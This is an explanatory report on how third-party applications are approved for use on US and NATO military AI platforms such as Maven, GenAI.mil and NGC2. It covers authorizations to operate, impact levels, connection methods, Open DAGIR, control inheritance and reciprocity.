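# Security and accreditation of third-party applications on military AI platforms

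## Military AI platforms and the approval of software

A military AI platform is a shared software environment, run by or for an armed force, that supplies many applications with data, computing, AI models and user access. In the United States and NATO, a growing share of command, intelligence and office work runs on a few such platforms, and much of the software on them comes from outside companies. Several people must complete their parts of the approval process before a government official can approve this software for use. Most of the public evidence on this process is American, with some from NATO, and much of it comes from officials and vendors who want the platforms to succeed. Other armed forces may do things differently.

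Take an invented but ordinary case. A small company sells a planning tool, a program in which staff officers draft an operation, assign units to tasks and compare options. Officers in an Army division have seen it and want it on the command platform they already use. Five parties have to act before a soldier can open it:

- The vendor adapts the tool to the platform, documents how it works and fixes the faults that others find.
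- The platform operator, often another company, gives the tool a place to run and connects it to user accounts and data.
- The program office, the government team that owns the platform, decides whether the tool is worth having and finds the money.
- An assessor who does not work for the vendor tests the tool's protections and writes down what fails.
- The authorizing official, who has the formal power to grant, limit or withdraw permission, reads the assessment and decides whether to accept the risk that remains.

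Any of the five can stall the tool, but only the authorizing official can approve it. The division that wanted the tool does not make any of these decisions.

Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the nine companies will share $93.6 million over one year to build applications for the Army's new command platform. They include Onebrief, which is known for planning software. The contracts pay for building the applications, but permission to run them is a separate decision.

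### Four platforms

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar data and documents on one map. AI models mark possible targets, and a user can compare the available weapons, order a strike and watch the result. Palantir is the prime software integrator, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the think tank CSIS. "Maven" alone refers to a wider Pentagon program that began in 2017 and includes the platform. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) owns the platform. The office changed its name on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

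Maven's users work in the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the services and the intelligence agencies. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put their number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, in remarks reported by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Marine Corps widened its licensing on 1 October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to remarks by Cameron Stanley, who heads the office that owns the platform, reported by Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Vendors would have had difficulty finding out who was in charge that November, because Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*,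 who directs the platform's program. An anonymous source said that Army Col. Molly Solsbury, appointed director in August, no longer held the post.

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its own portal to commercial chatbots, in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal offered Google's Gemini first and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). People use it mostly for unclassified paperwork, such as plans, policy drafts, logistics and travel forms. By September, about 1.7 million people had used the portal, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day, according to Mazol's figures in Harper (2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

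Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new way of running a division or corps in the field. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) describes four layers: transport (radio and satellite links), infrastructure (computing), data and applications. An Army program office under Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor is responsible for NGC2. Anduril, a defense technology company, built the shared data foundation with Palantir, Raft, Striveworks and the Army, and now holds a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to develop it further. Soldiers of the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions tried the prototypes, and I Corps, which commands Army troops in the Pacific, is next. *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the corps commander, Lt. Gen. Matt McFarlane, wants the whole corps to have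 NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2027, but told reporters that the pace depends on resources.

NATO has its own version of Maven, which its communications agency bought from Palantir in 2025. Allied Command Operations, which is responsible for NATO's military operations, uses it to connect command systems across the alliance. It reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. Col. Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, calls it "NATO sovereign-owned with NATO data on NATO servers in NATO data centres." Since Palantir sells the underlying product, that ownership presumably covers the installation and the data more than the code.

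### Platform, application, model, integration layer

Jesse Tolleson, a senior Army acquisition official, has insisted that NGC2 is "not a single program, platform or product" (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*). That is a fair description of how the Army buys NGC2, which spans many contracts, including some for antennas. But its data foundation, with applications running on top, works as a platform, and that is the part that matters for approving software. III Armored Corps in Texas is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers for now, according to DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026), so it has the infrastructure to host a platform but not yet the platform itself.

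An application is the program a user opens for a task, such as the planning tool. A model is a trained program that turns an input into a label, a prediction or text. On its own, a model has no screen, user accounts or files. In Maven, computer-vision models pick out likely targets in live video, and the application draws a yellow box around each one and prompts a human to check it. Vendors can also ship a model and an application together. ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, is an OpenAI model inside an application that adds chats, stored files, projects and custom assistants. An official who approves "ChatGPT" is therefore approving both a model and an application, which have somewhat different faults.

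The integration layer is the part of a platform that connects applications to shared data, user identities, models and one another. In NGC2 this is mostly the data layer, which *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract* (McMiler, 2026) identifies as Anduril's Lattice software. In Maven it is Palantir's own platform. US Central Command's Maven installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a figure CSIS takes from the journalist Katrina Manson. A Palantir component called the Artificial Intelligence Platform connects language models to Maven's tools. NATO's Maven also connects command systems to several models, including ones from Meta and the French company Mistral AI. GenAI.mil appears to need a simpler integration layer, because it mainly lets users log on and choose a chatbot.

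### A hard case for "third-party"

A third-party application is software that runs on a platform but was made by neither the platform's operator nor the government office that owns the platform. The company's planning tool is a clear example. The division's soldiers might instead get tired of waiting and build their own planning app with the platform vendor's tools.

People already build software on military AI platforms. Maven includes Maven Logic, which Palantir documentation reviewed by CSIS calls a "no-code development tool". Users can build and release functions with it that run on language models. A senior official said earlier in 2026 that Pentagon staff had made 100,000 agents, small AI assistants for particular jobs, on GenAI.mil. Col. David counted more than 50 applications built in and deployed on NATO's Maven during 2025, but did not specify whether soldiers, NATO staff or contractors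 made them.

The definition literally covers the soldiers' app, because a division neither operates nor owns the platform. It should apply even if all the code that runs belongs to the platform vendor, with no outside company or unfamiliar component involved. The soldiers arranged the pieces, and that arrangement determines which data the app reads and what it does with the answer. Neither the vendor nor the owning office made those choices.

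The risks differ, though. An assessor of the purchased tool has to consider its code, the company behind it and the access it gets. For the soldiers' app, the concerns are almost entirely access and logic, and there is no vendor to question. If the owning office's staff had built the same app, it would not count as third-party. The term depends on who is responsible for the software, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is.

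### What an authorization to operate is

No test can prove that a large program is free of exploitable flaws. An armed force therefore has to accept some risk to run any software, but running everything it was offered would soon expose its secrets. A named official decides which weaknesses are acceptable for the sake of the mission. The official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system is called an authorization to operate (ATO). NATO and many vendors still use the older term, accreditation.

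The official accepts the risk only for specific components and connections within a defined boundary, and only for a particular network, group of users and kind of data, until a set date. Before accepting it, the official has a list of the weaknesses the assessor found and the dates by which the vendor promises to fix them. If an official authorizes the planning tool for an exercise on an unclassified network, the division may not load a real war plan into it, even though the code is identical. The official can also refuse authorization, allow only a test, attach conditions, or withdraw the authorization later.

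An ATO therefore does not certify that software is secure. An official can authorize a system with serious known vulnerabilities because the need is urgent, and a well-made product can lack an ATO because no government office ever asked for it. When vendors advertise their authorizations, readers should ask who accepted which risks, and for which setting. NATO's Maven, for example, received full security accreditation for classified networks, which Col. David described as authorization "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". Although that scope is very broad, outsiders cannot tell from it which weaknesses the official accepted, or what status applications added later will have.

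### The Risk Management Framework

From 2014 the Pentagon reached these decisions through the Risk Management Framework, a process that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, wrote for federal systems. The Pentagon announced a successor in September 2025, but the older framework still supplies most of the vocabulary. In its current form it has seven steps, which for the planning tool would go roughly like this:

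1. Prepare. The program office settles who is responsible for the tool, what lies inside its boundary and which official will decide.
2. Categorize. The office rates as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow if an enemy read the tool's information, altered it or cut off access to it. A stolen operation plan would rate high.
3. Select. Those ratings lead to a list of security controls from a standard catalogue: smart-card log-in, encryption, a record of who opened which file. For a serious system the list runs to several hundred.
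4. Implement. The vendor and the platform operator put the controls in place and describe each one in writing. The platform may already supply some of them.
5. Assess. The assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, scans the software and reports what does not work. The vendor answers with a dated plan of repairs.
6. Authorize. The authorizing official weighs the security plan, the assessment and the list of repairs, and signs or declines. A signature usually holds for up to three years.
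7. Monitor. The program office watches for new weaknesses and for changes that would make the signature out of date.

Vendors and officials have commonly said that authorization takes many months, sometimes more than a year. The signature is quick, but the vendor must first produce written evidence for hundreds of controls, wait for an assessor, fix what the assessor finds and wait again. Much of this has to happen in order, since a control cannot be tested until the vendor has installed it. A small company faces an extra delay at the start because it needs a government sponsor, and sponsors prefer products that are already authorized elsewhere.

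Officials' incentives also lengthen the wait for approval. An official who approves software too early may have to answer for a breach, but when approval is late, soldiers go without the tool and seldom know whom to blame. Some of the delay is useful because assessors find real vulnerabilities in that time.

More fundamentally, the framework, as most offices practised it, approved software as it stood at one point in time. A significant change could require the vendor to go through assessment again. That was tolerable when a command system got a new version every year or two. According to Walker, Taylor has described developers on NGC2 working beside soldiers in the field and producing solutions "in a matter of weeks". If approval takes nine months and the software changes every three weeks, the version assessed will have been replaced by the time the official approves it.

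### Impact levels

Vendors often quote a second credential, the impact level (IL), which is the Pentagon's grade for a cloud service based on the sensitivity of the data it may hold. Impact levels are separate from the framework's low, moderate and high ratings, despite the similar name. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information. IL4 and IL5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is kept from general release by law or policy, and IL5 has the stricter protections. IL6 covers information classified up to Secret, and Top Secret material falls outside the scale. The scale skips IL1 and IL3 because the Pentagon merged those early levels into their neighbours.

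Vincent reported that Pentagon press releases indicate Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil have all cleared IL5. Strictly, the grade applies to the cloud environment that hosts each model. Users can work there on a sensitive personnel matter or an internal budget draft but may not enter a Secret order. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks as well. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, as saying that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on".

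The impact level can determine whether the company's planning tool is of any use. If its cloud host has IL5, the division can draft training schedules in the tool but not its war plans, which are Secret. For those, the company needs a second installation on an IL6 service, probably staff with clearances to maintain it, and a new decision from an authorizing official. The IL6 grade does not settle that decision, because it covers only the host, not the tool. It also has little bearing on the servers that NGC2 units carry into the field, where the authorizing official has to consider lost connections and captured equipment.

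## How outside applications connect to a platform

The company's planning tool needs the platform mainly for its data. To plan a brigade's move usefully, the tool needs data on the brigade's location and fuel. The company can run the tool inside the platform in a package called a container, run it elsewhere and exchange data through a programming interface, or build it with the platform's own toolkit. This choice determines where the data goes and who can change the code, so much of the tool's security is settled before it is assessed.

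To compare the three, suppose an officer working on the plan asks how much fuel one battalion has. The steps below follow common engineering practice because most of the inner workings of Maven and NGC2 are not public.

### A container inside the platform

A container holds a program and the supporting software it needs, so the program runs the same way on any server equipped for containers. An outside company gives its container to the platform operator, who runs it on the platform's machines alongside other companies' containers.

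1. The officer logs on to the platform with a smart card and opens the planning tool. The platform gives the tool a token, a short-lived digital pass that identifies the officer.
2. The tool sends a request for the battalion's fuel figure to the platform's data service, over the platform's internal network, and attaches the token.
3. The data service checks that the officer may see the battalion's records and that the tool may ask for them.
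4. The data service returns the figure, and the tool puts it into the plan. The data has not left the platform.

The tool can use its own memory, the storage the operator assigned to it and the network connections the operator opened. On a well-configured platform, this gives it little access. But an outside company's code runs on the same machines as everyone else's, so a configuration mistake could expose far more than the fuel figure.

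The company writes the updates and the operator installs them, so the company cannot quietly change a program that soldiers are using. Urgent repairs also have to wait for the operator.

If the Army replaced the platform, the package would probably run on the new one, because container formats are widely shared. Its connections would break, though, because the new platform would have different log-on and data services. It might also store fuel in gallons and under another name. Fixing this would be a modest job for a tool that makes a few simple requests, but could come close to a rewrite for one that relies on the old platform's services at every step.

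### An external application and an interface

An application programming interface (API) defines the requests that one program accepts from another and the format of each response. In this arrangement, the planning tool runs on a separate server, perhaps in the company's own cloud, and communicates with the platform only through the API.

1. The officer opens the tool at its own address and logs on there, ideally through the government's log-in service.
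2. The tool's server asks the platform for the battalion's fuel figure and presents a credential that the platform operator issued to the tool.
3. A gateway at the edge of the platform checks whether the credential covers this kind of record, logs the request and passes it to the data service.
4. The figure travels back to the tool's server, which shows it to the officer and can keep a copy.

A tool that connects through the platform's API never runs on the platform's machines. It receives only the data that the API returns, and it may have permission to send something back, such as a finished plan. The weak point is the copy of the data on the vendor's server, because the platform's permissions no longer protect it and it remains there even if the platform's operator cancels the tool's credential. An authorizing official therefore has to consider that server as well as the platform.

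A company whose tool connects to the platform through an API can update the tool without the platform operator's help, within the limits of its own authorization. But if the operator changes the API, the tool may suddenly stop working. Applications often use AI models through an API too, sending text to a model on another server and receiving text back.

Replacing the platform does the least damage with this arrangement. The tool keeps its users and saved plans but gets no fresh data until the company builds a connection to the new platform.

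The Pentagon has bought infrastructure meant for connecting outside applications. CDAO's *DoD Chief Digital and AI Office Announces Award of Edge Data Integration* (2024) describes a network of large and small computing nodes through which units in the field share data. Other companies' applications can connect to it through open APIs.

### An application built with the platform's toolkit

Some platforms include tools for building applications on them. Palantir's toolkit depends on what the company calls an ontology, a model of the real world laid over the databases. In the ontology, a battalion is a single object with properties such as location and fuel, even if the data comes from a dozen separate systems. A builder arranges maps, tables and buttons on a screen and links them to these objects, often without writing code.

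The officer, already logged on to the platform, opens the planning application there. A table in the application refers to the fuel property of the battalion object. The platform finds the database that holds the figure, checks the officer's permissions, fetches the figure and fills in the table. The application's builder supplied only the layout and perhaps a short function that divides the fuel by the battalion's daily consumption.

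Such an application can use only the objects and actions that the toolkit offers and its permissions allow. It can still do harm, for example by showing hundreds of officers a wrong consumption rate. Anyone with editing rights can change the application, possibly within minutes, while the platform vendor updates the toolkit it depends on. If the Army replaced the platform, it could export the data but would have to rebuild the application from scratch.

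Real products mix these arrangements. When Palantir announced its Maven awards in 2024, it said that other vendors could build applications "within the platform or on other platforms", using open APIs and its Ontology Software Development Kits. The kits are code libraries that let an outside program request Palantir's objects by name. MSS Training Hub's *TM 40L Software Engineer*, an unofficial draft manual of unclear origin, describes engineers using one to log external applications on to Maven and query its objects. A kit like this saves the outside developer a lot of work, but it also fills the developer's code with references to one vendor's ontology, which makes the application harder to move.

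Vendors' descriptions often leave the type of connection unclear. Gallatin AI makes Navigator, which forecasts how much fuel, ammunition and food a force will need. According to Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* (2026), Navigator "runs natively" within Maven and can take in data from Army systems through secure APIs. "Natively" could mean that Navigator runs in a container or that it was built with Palantir's toolkit. Buyers should ask which, because it affects how much of Navigator they could keep if they changed platforms.

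### Open DAGIR

In May 2024 the CDAO, the office that owns Maven, announced Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories (Open DAGIR), a framework for buying platforms and applications from different companies. In the Department of Defense's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities*, the office said that industry and government would combine data platforms, development tools, services and applications. The government would keep ownership of its data, and companies would keep their intellectual property.

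The central rule, which the CDAO set out in a January 2025 technical paper, is that the choice of vendor for one layer must not determine the vendor for another. If the Army buys its data platform from Palantir, it should still be able to buy a planning tool from a small company, and to replace either one later without losing the other.

Applications should reach data through open APIs, and the system should be modular, so that the government can change one part without rebuilding the rest. Developers also need somewhere to build and test. For the field network, the CDAO planned a common development environment and an app store where users could choose applications, including those from outside companies.

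The framework also covers purchasing. CDAO's *Open DAGIR* lists lasting access to infrastructure that the government owns and contractors operate, licences for widely used applications, and an open process for testing and buying new ones.

Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI’s users ‘from hundreds to thousands’ worldwide* (2024) reports that the CDAO awarded Palantir the main Maven contract, worth up to $480 million over five years, without competition because the Pentagon had determined that no other company could meet its requirements. Other companies could compete to supply applications for Maven, but not the platform itself.

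### The $33 million agreement

In the same week, the CDAO gave Palantir a separate $33 million agreement to bring software from other vendors and the government into the Maven data environment. It was a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many federal purchasing rules. The Pentagon was thus paying the platform's operator to help other companies, including possible competitors, onto the platform.

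The Pentagon calls this environment government-owned and contractor-operated. A senior defense official told reporters that the government would own the data, the infrastructure that holds it and the related processing, according to Defense Daily. The official classed Maven separately, under "enterprise licenses for mature applications". Palantir also described the $480 million contract as one for licenses. The Pentagon therefore seems to own the data and infrastructure but license the Maven software.

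The planned route for vendors began with the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. CDAO staff would turn the commands' needs into technical requirements and publish them. Companies would then compete, and the most promising products would go into the Global Information Dominance Experiments, trials that the Pentagon ran every 90 days with the commands.

A senior official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon getting ready to onboard new vendors and applications for CJADC2 tech* said the Pentagon would "compete the applications outside of the Palantir ecosystem" and then direct Palantir to take on the chosen developers as subcontractors. The developers would not necessarily get their own contracts with the government. The government would choose the applications, at least formally, but a small company would work under Palantir, the platform's operator,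 and need Palantir's engineers for access, testing and repairs.

The official distinguished between applications that meet an urgent need, which the Pentagon might drop after a short time, and those it wants to keep. Defense Daily reported that about $50 million was available for urgent applications under another agreement. The lasting ones would move into Palantir's main Maven contract and become part of what the official called the "Palantir stack". This move seems to work against the aim of keeping the layers separate, because the more closely an application fits Palantir's software, the more work it takes to run it anywhere else.

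The first call for vendors concerned logistics under attack. According to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Issues Inaugural Industry Challenge to Develop Data Ontology for Enterprise Workflows*, the CDAO wanted live supply data, analysis and applications that it could integrate into Maven's workflow. DEFCON AI, which makes planning and simulation software, announced that the CDAO had rated its ARTIV product "awardable" in this challenge. A government office can buy an awardable product without holding another competition, but the rating is not an order or an authorization to operate.

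In January 2025 the office said it had set up "clear onboarding pathways" into Maven and a development environment that new vendors could enter more easily. CDAO (2025) did not say how many companies had completed the route, so its progress report doesn't show how well the route worked.

Authorization remained slow. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that choosing a vendor could now take less than ten days, but that the whole path from a public call for proposals to an ATO "could be 18 months". Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) quotes him as calling permission to test and operate on Pentagon networks one of the "clear bottlenecks". In 2024 Shannon Clark of Palantir had told reporters that commercial software could be running "in days and weeks, not months and years". Both may be right, because they were describing different parts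 of the process, but Stanley's figure matters more to a small company waiting to be paid.

### Open DAGIR in 2026

The Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly in 2026 whether Open DAGIR still governs its purchases. The framework's web page was still online in December 2025. When the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, the Pentagon said in a notice that existing programs, calls for proposals and partnerships would continue. The notice, as Newsroom America published it, does not mention Open DAGIR and directs companies to a new website. Vincent reports that the office has removed basic details about its priorities and structure from that site.

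Some projects begun under the framework have continued in altered form, including Advana, the Pentagon's main platform for analysing business and management data. In 2025 the CDAO was moving Advana from a single contractor to a contract open to many vendors. Advana is now called the War Data Platform, and the office has split it into three programs. Andrew Mapes, the office's deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that Advana had accumulated many tools that may not have served the whole department, and that the office was now concentrating on the data layer. This focus still fits the idea of a shared foundation, but it suggests that the office is less willing to support a large and varied collection of applications.

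Stanley also puts less weight on owning software. Stanley told the September audience "I'll pay a license for that" instead of owning a product, and would leave development to the company. This is consistent with Open DAGIR, which always allowed licensed applications. But a licence gives the Pentagon only the rights written into it, so the terms on data and exit matter a great deal.

On this evidence, the Pentagon still follows much of the framework but has stopped using its name, at least in public. Whether the rule about separate layers is still binding is less clear.

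### Open interfaces, owned data and portable applications

Officials and vendors often use "open" for three separate properties. A platform has open interfaces if outside programs can connect to it through documented APIs. The government owns its data if it has the right to take the data and use it elsewhere. An application is portable if it can run on another platform without a major rewrite. A commercial weather service may have an excellent public API and still own its forecasts. An army may own all its data but be unable to move its applications to another platform.

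NATO's Maven seems to be an example of the latter. Col. David told the military communications association AFCEA that NATO owns its data and controls all software revisions and updates. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Fiona Bradley of Palantir goes further, saying the alliance owns all the system's software, though she may mean only the installed copy.

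The vendor and NATO both say the platform also has open interfaces. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) summarised NATO's original announcement, in which NATO said that users could add analytical tools from other vendors while everyone worked from the same data. NATO's Maven also complies with two alliance standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, for writing security labels and binding them to data, so other systems that follow these standards should be able to read the labels.

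These applications are not portable between platforms. Suppose a NATO officer uses Palantir's toolkit to build an application that tracks hostile drones, and NATO then moves to a European platform. NATO could take its drone reports and their labels with it, but its staff would have to rebuild the application's screens and functions, because these refer to objects in Palantir's ontology. Even if NATO fully owned the current software, it could only keep the old platform running.

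A move between two American platforms shows a similar split between data and application. GAMECHANGER is a tool for searching Pentagon policy documents. In June 2026 the CDAO moved its search functions from the War Data Platform to GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal, where more people could use them. According to CDAO (2026), GenAI.mil was integrating GAMECHANGER's data into its AI platforms, beginning with Google's Gemini Enterprise. The documents moved because the Pentagon controlled them. GenAI.mil apparently supplied its own way of searching them, so the original application did not have to be portable.

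### How many applications, and whose

Of these platforms, NGC2 has the highest published number of outside companies. In August 2026 it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The applications handle radio communications, electronic warfare, planning, drone operations and unit tracking.

The vendors oddly outnumber the applications. Several companies may have worked on one application, or the total may include makers of radios and other equipment. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) describes NGC2 as a mix of connected hardware and software. The figures therefore do not show that 60 companies each have an application running on the platform, or how those applications connect. The count could include both a tool in a container and a radio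 that sends its position through an API.

An NGC2 vendor may also have to connect to two data layers. According to Palantir, the Army chose Palantir's Foundry in June 2026 as the data layer in the cloud and Anduril's Lattice as the one for units in the field. Palantir welcomed the decision as a common baseline for future applications. The planning tool might read a division's supply records from Foundry at headquarters and then depend on Lattice in a command vehicle with a poor radio link. The company has to write and maintain a connection to each layer unless the Army has integrated the two well enough for one connection to serve both.

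Most of the more than 50 NATO applications that Col. David counted for 2025 were not commercial products. David told a conference in Brussels in 2026 that Palantir's engineers supply the software and system models, while "warfighters" build the new applications, as reported in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). At the conference, David put the number at under 50, so the public evidence supports no figure more exact than "about 50".

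Other NATO accounts support this description of the builders. At a four-day event in November 2025, military and civilian staff learned to use Maven's building tools, then built applications with them. The organisers had picked five teams from 31 proposals, and the winning team built an application that helps staff detect drones and decide how to respond, according to the alliance's communications agency (NCIA, 2025). The Joint Warfare Centre, a NATO training headquarters in Norway, has run a separate Maven course for developers. David expected "hundreds of builders" by the end of 2026.

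These applications are third-party at most in the broad sense that includes a planning app a division built for itself. They show that staff can use Palantir's toolkit, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an outside company can deploy its own code on NATO's Maven.

Better evidence about outside applications comes from a smaller group of commercial integrations. David said that the task force had connected companies from France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom after an industry day in November 2025. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, had also chosen 10 prototypes from 425 applicants for integration. David did not say how many of these had moved beyond a demonstration or what data they could reach.

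## What a platform's approval covers, and when it can be reused

Connecting the planning tool to the platform does not authorize the tool. The company still faces several hundred security controls and will want to reuse as much finished work as it can. It can rely on protections the platform already provides (control inheritance) and ask a second official to accept the assessment the first official used (reciprocity). Once it has an ATO, it can also try to keep the ATO valid while the software changes (continuous authorization).

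Vendors tend to blur inheritance, reciprocity and continuous authorization, but each depends on a different assumption. Inheritance works only if the platform's protections cover the tool. Reciprocity works best if the second organization uses the tool much as the first did, and continuous authorization needs monitoring that detects important changes. A planning tool could inherit almost every control on an Army platform and still have to start the approval process again with an Air Force official.

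### Control inheritance

The platform operator or its cloud provider does all the work for an inherited control, and the application's paperwork refers to theirs. For a shared control, they split the work with the application's maker. The maker does all the work for an application-owned control.

The table applies this to the planning tool, which runs in a container on the platform. All seven controls are in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's baseline for moderate-impact systems. The division of duties is illustrative, because every platform divides them a little differently.

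| Control | Platform operator or cloud provider | Planning tool's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access control | Guards the server rooms | Nothing |
| Audit record generation | Collects and stores the logs | Records who opened or changed a plan |
| Flaw remediation | Patches the servers and the container system | Repairs the tool and the libraries packed with it |
| System backup | Copies the tool's storage | Makes sure a restored plan is complete |
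| Access enforcement | Limits the platform data that the tool can request | Decides who may read or edit each plan |
| Information input validation | Nothing | Rejects malformed or hostile files |
| Developer testing | Nothing | Tests the code and fixes what fails |

The maker is solely responsible for two of these seven controls, shares responsibility for four, and has no responsibility for one. Its share of the full list is smaller, because that list contains many more controls on buildings, networks and staff. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a platform can satisfy more than 80 percent of the required controls. If 300 controls applied to the planning tool, the maker would have fewer than 60 left to satisfy.

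That figure is for software designed to run on such a platform. A commercial product with its own log-in system and database will inherit less, and a tool that runs on the company's server and connects through an API inherits very little. The percentage is also a share of controls, so it doesn't measure risk. Guarding a data centre accounts for many controls and input validation for only one, but an attacker could find it easier to get in through a malicious file.

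Inheritance goes wrong most easily with shared controls. Suppose the platform stores every log entry it receives, but the tool never writes one when an officer exports a plan. The operator's documents correctly describe a logging service, and the company's documents refer to it. After a leak, investigators would have a complete record of who logged on but no record of who exported the plan.

The evidence can also become outdated. Carroll describes programs that copy the cloud provider's assessment into their own package by hand. When an assessor later finds a new weakness in the cloud service, the copy doesn't change.

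### Provisional authorization and FedStart

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, issues provisional authorizations for cloud services. A provisional authorization is meant for other officials to build on, not as a trial. Under *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) instruction in force since 8 September, DISA approves the cloud service, but an authorizing official must still issue an ATO for software that a company delivers over it.

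Palantir sells access to its approved environment through a product called FedStart. An outside company supplies its application in a container, and Palantir runs it on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. Palantir's brochure *The Future of GovTech* (2023) advertises that FedStart "meets every control for FedRAMP and IL5". FedRAMP is the federal government's program for assessing cloud services.

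This claim cannot be literally true of the applications, because Palantir cannot validate input inside another company's code by hosting it. The claim makes more sense for the environment, since the brochure's examples, such as encryption, scanning and boundary protection, are mostly services a host can provide. A small company would have trouble building all that itself, so FedStart may well save it a lot of work. The brochure lists consultants, auditors, infrastructure and engineering time among the costs to compare but gives no amounts, and the savings it implies are the seller's own claim.

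An application can inherit protections from several layers. In *Google Public Sector and Palantir collaborate to bring Google Cloud to FedStart*, Palmer (2025) announced that Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise would be the first application on a version of FedStart that runs on Google's cloud. Google would protect the data centres, Palantir would manage the environment above them, and Anthropic would remain responsible for its application. Palmer, a Google executive, promised a faster route to approval at IL5 but wrote that Google was still "committed to certifying" its entire US cloud at that level. An application on this stack can inherit IL5 protections only from the parts of Google's cloud that have them.

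### PFCS Forward

In February 2026 Palantir announced that DISA had extended the IL5 and IL6 provisional authorizations of its Palantir Federal Cloud Service (PFCS) to hardware the customer chooses. This version, PFCS Forward, can run in an army's own data centre or on a small server in the back of a vehicle, so the authorizations can apply where NGC2 units work.

Palantir calls the model "authorize once, use many". Every customer inherits the same package of evidence, including a record in eMASS, the Pentagon's system for authorization paperwork. Customers still need an ATO, according to Palantir's announcement. Palantir says they can get one much sooner because they no longer have to implement, document and assess the software's security controls at each site, but it does not say how much sooner.

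The phrase "software security controls" matters because moving the same software out of a cloud changes who handles the other controls. A cloud provider guards its data centre, so an application there inherits physical access control, but soldiers have to guard a server in a command vehicle themselves. Their authorizing official has to ask what an enemy could read from the server if they had to abandon the vehicle, who can plug something into it, and how it will get repairs after two weeks without a connection. DISA's package may describe how the software encrypts its disks, but it can't describe the physical security of the place where the division parks the vehicle.

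Palantir says FedStart companies can now deploy on such hardware too. That would be convenient for the planning tool's maker, since the same package could support one installation at headquarters and another in the field. The two installations would still expose the tool to different risks.

### Is an application approved because its platform is?

Carroll reports that program managers and contractors commonly treat a provisional authorization, or another program's ATO, as blanket approval for their own mission. They reason, roughly, that an application is approved because it runs on an approved platform.

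The claim that a platform is approved is often true, but only within the limits set by the official who approved it. If the platform has only a provisional authorization, no official has yet accepted the risk of using it for the division's mission. If it has an ATO for unclassified work, that approval is valid but does not cover work on a war plan.

Whether the application runs on the platform depends on how it connects. A planning tool in a container that uses only the platform's services runs on the platform. If the container sends text to an AI model on the vendor's own server, part of the application runs elsewhere. A tool that connects only through the API does not run on the platform, although its vendor may still advertise it as available "on Maven".

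Even if both claims are true, the conclusion follows only if the official's approval also covers whatever runs on the platform, and it usually doesn't.

An official could write the platform's authorization to cover any application that soldiers build with its toolkit, provided that the application uses only data already on the platform and passes certain checks. The division's home-made planning app might then need no ATO of its own. But its permission would depend on the terms the official signed, and would lapse if somebody connected the app to a new data source. A buyer who is told that an application is "covered" by the platform should ask to see those terms.

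### Reciprocity

Reciprocity means accepting another organisation's security assessment instead of repeating it. This saves assessment work, but an official at the receiving organisation still has to decide whether to accept the risk. The Pentagon's 2024 reciprocity playbook, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *DoD CIO debuts cybersecurity reciprocity playbook to streamline system authorizations*, tells the department's components to share their authorization packages with the owners of affected information and connected systems. Officials can then accept earlier assessments of software they intend to deploy.

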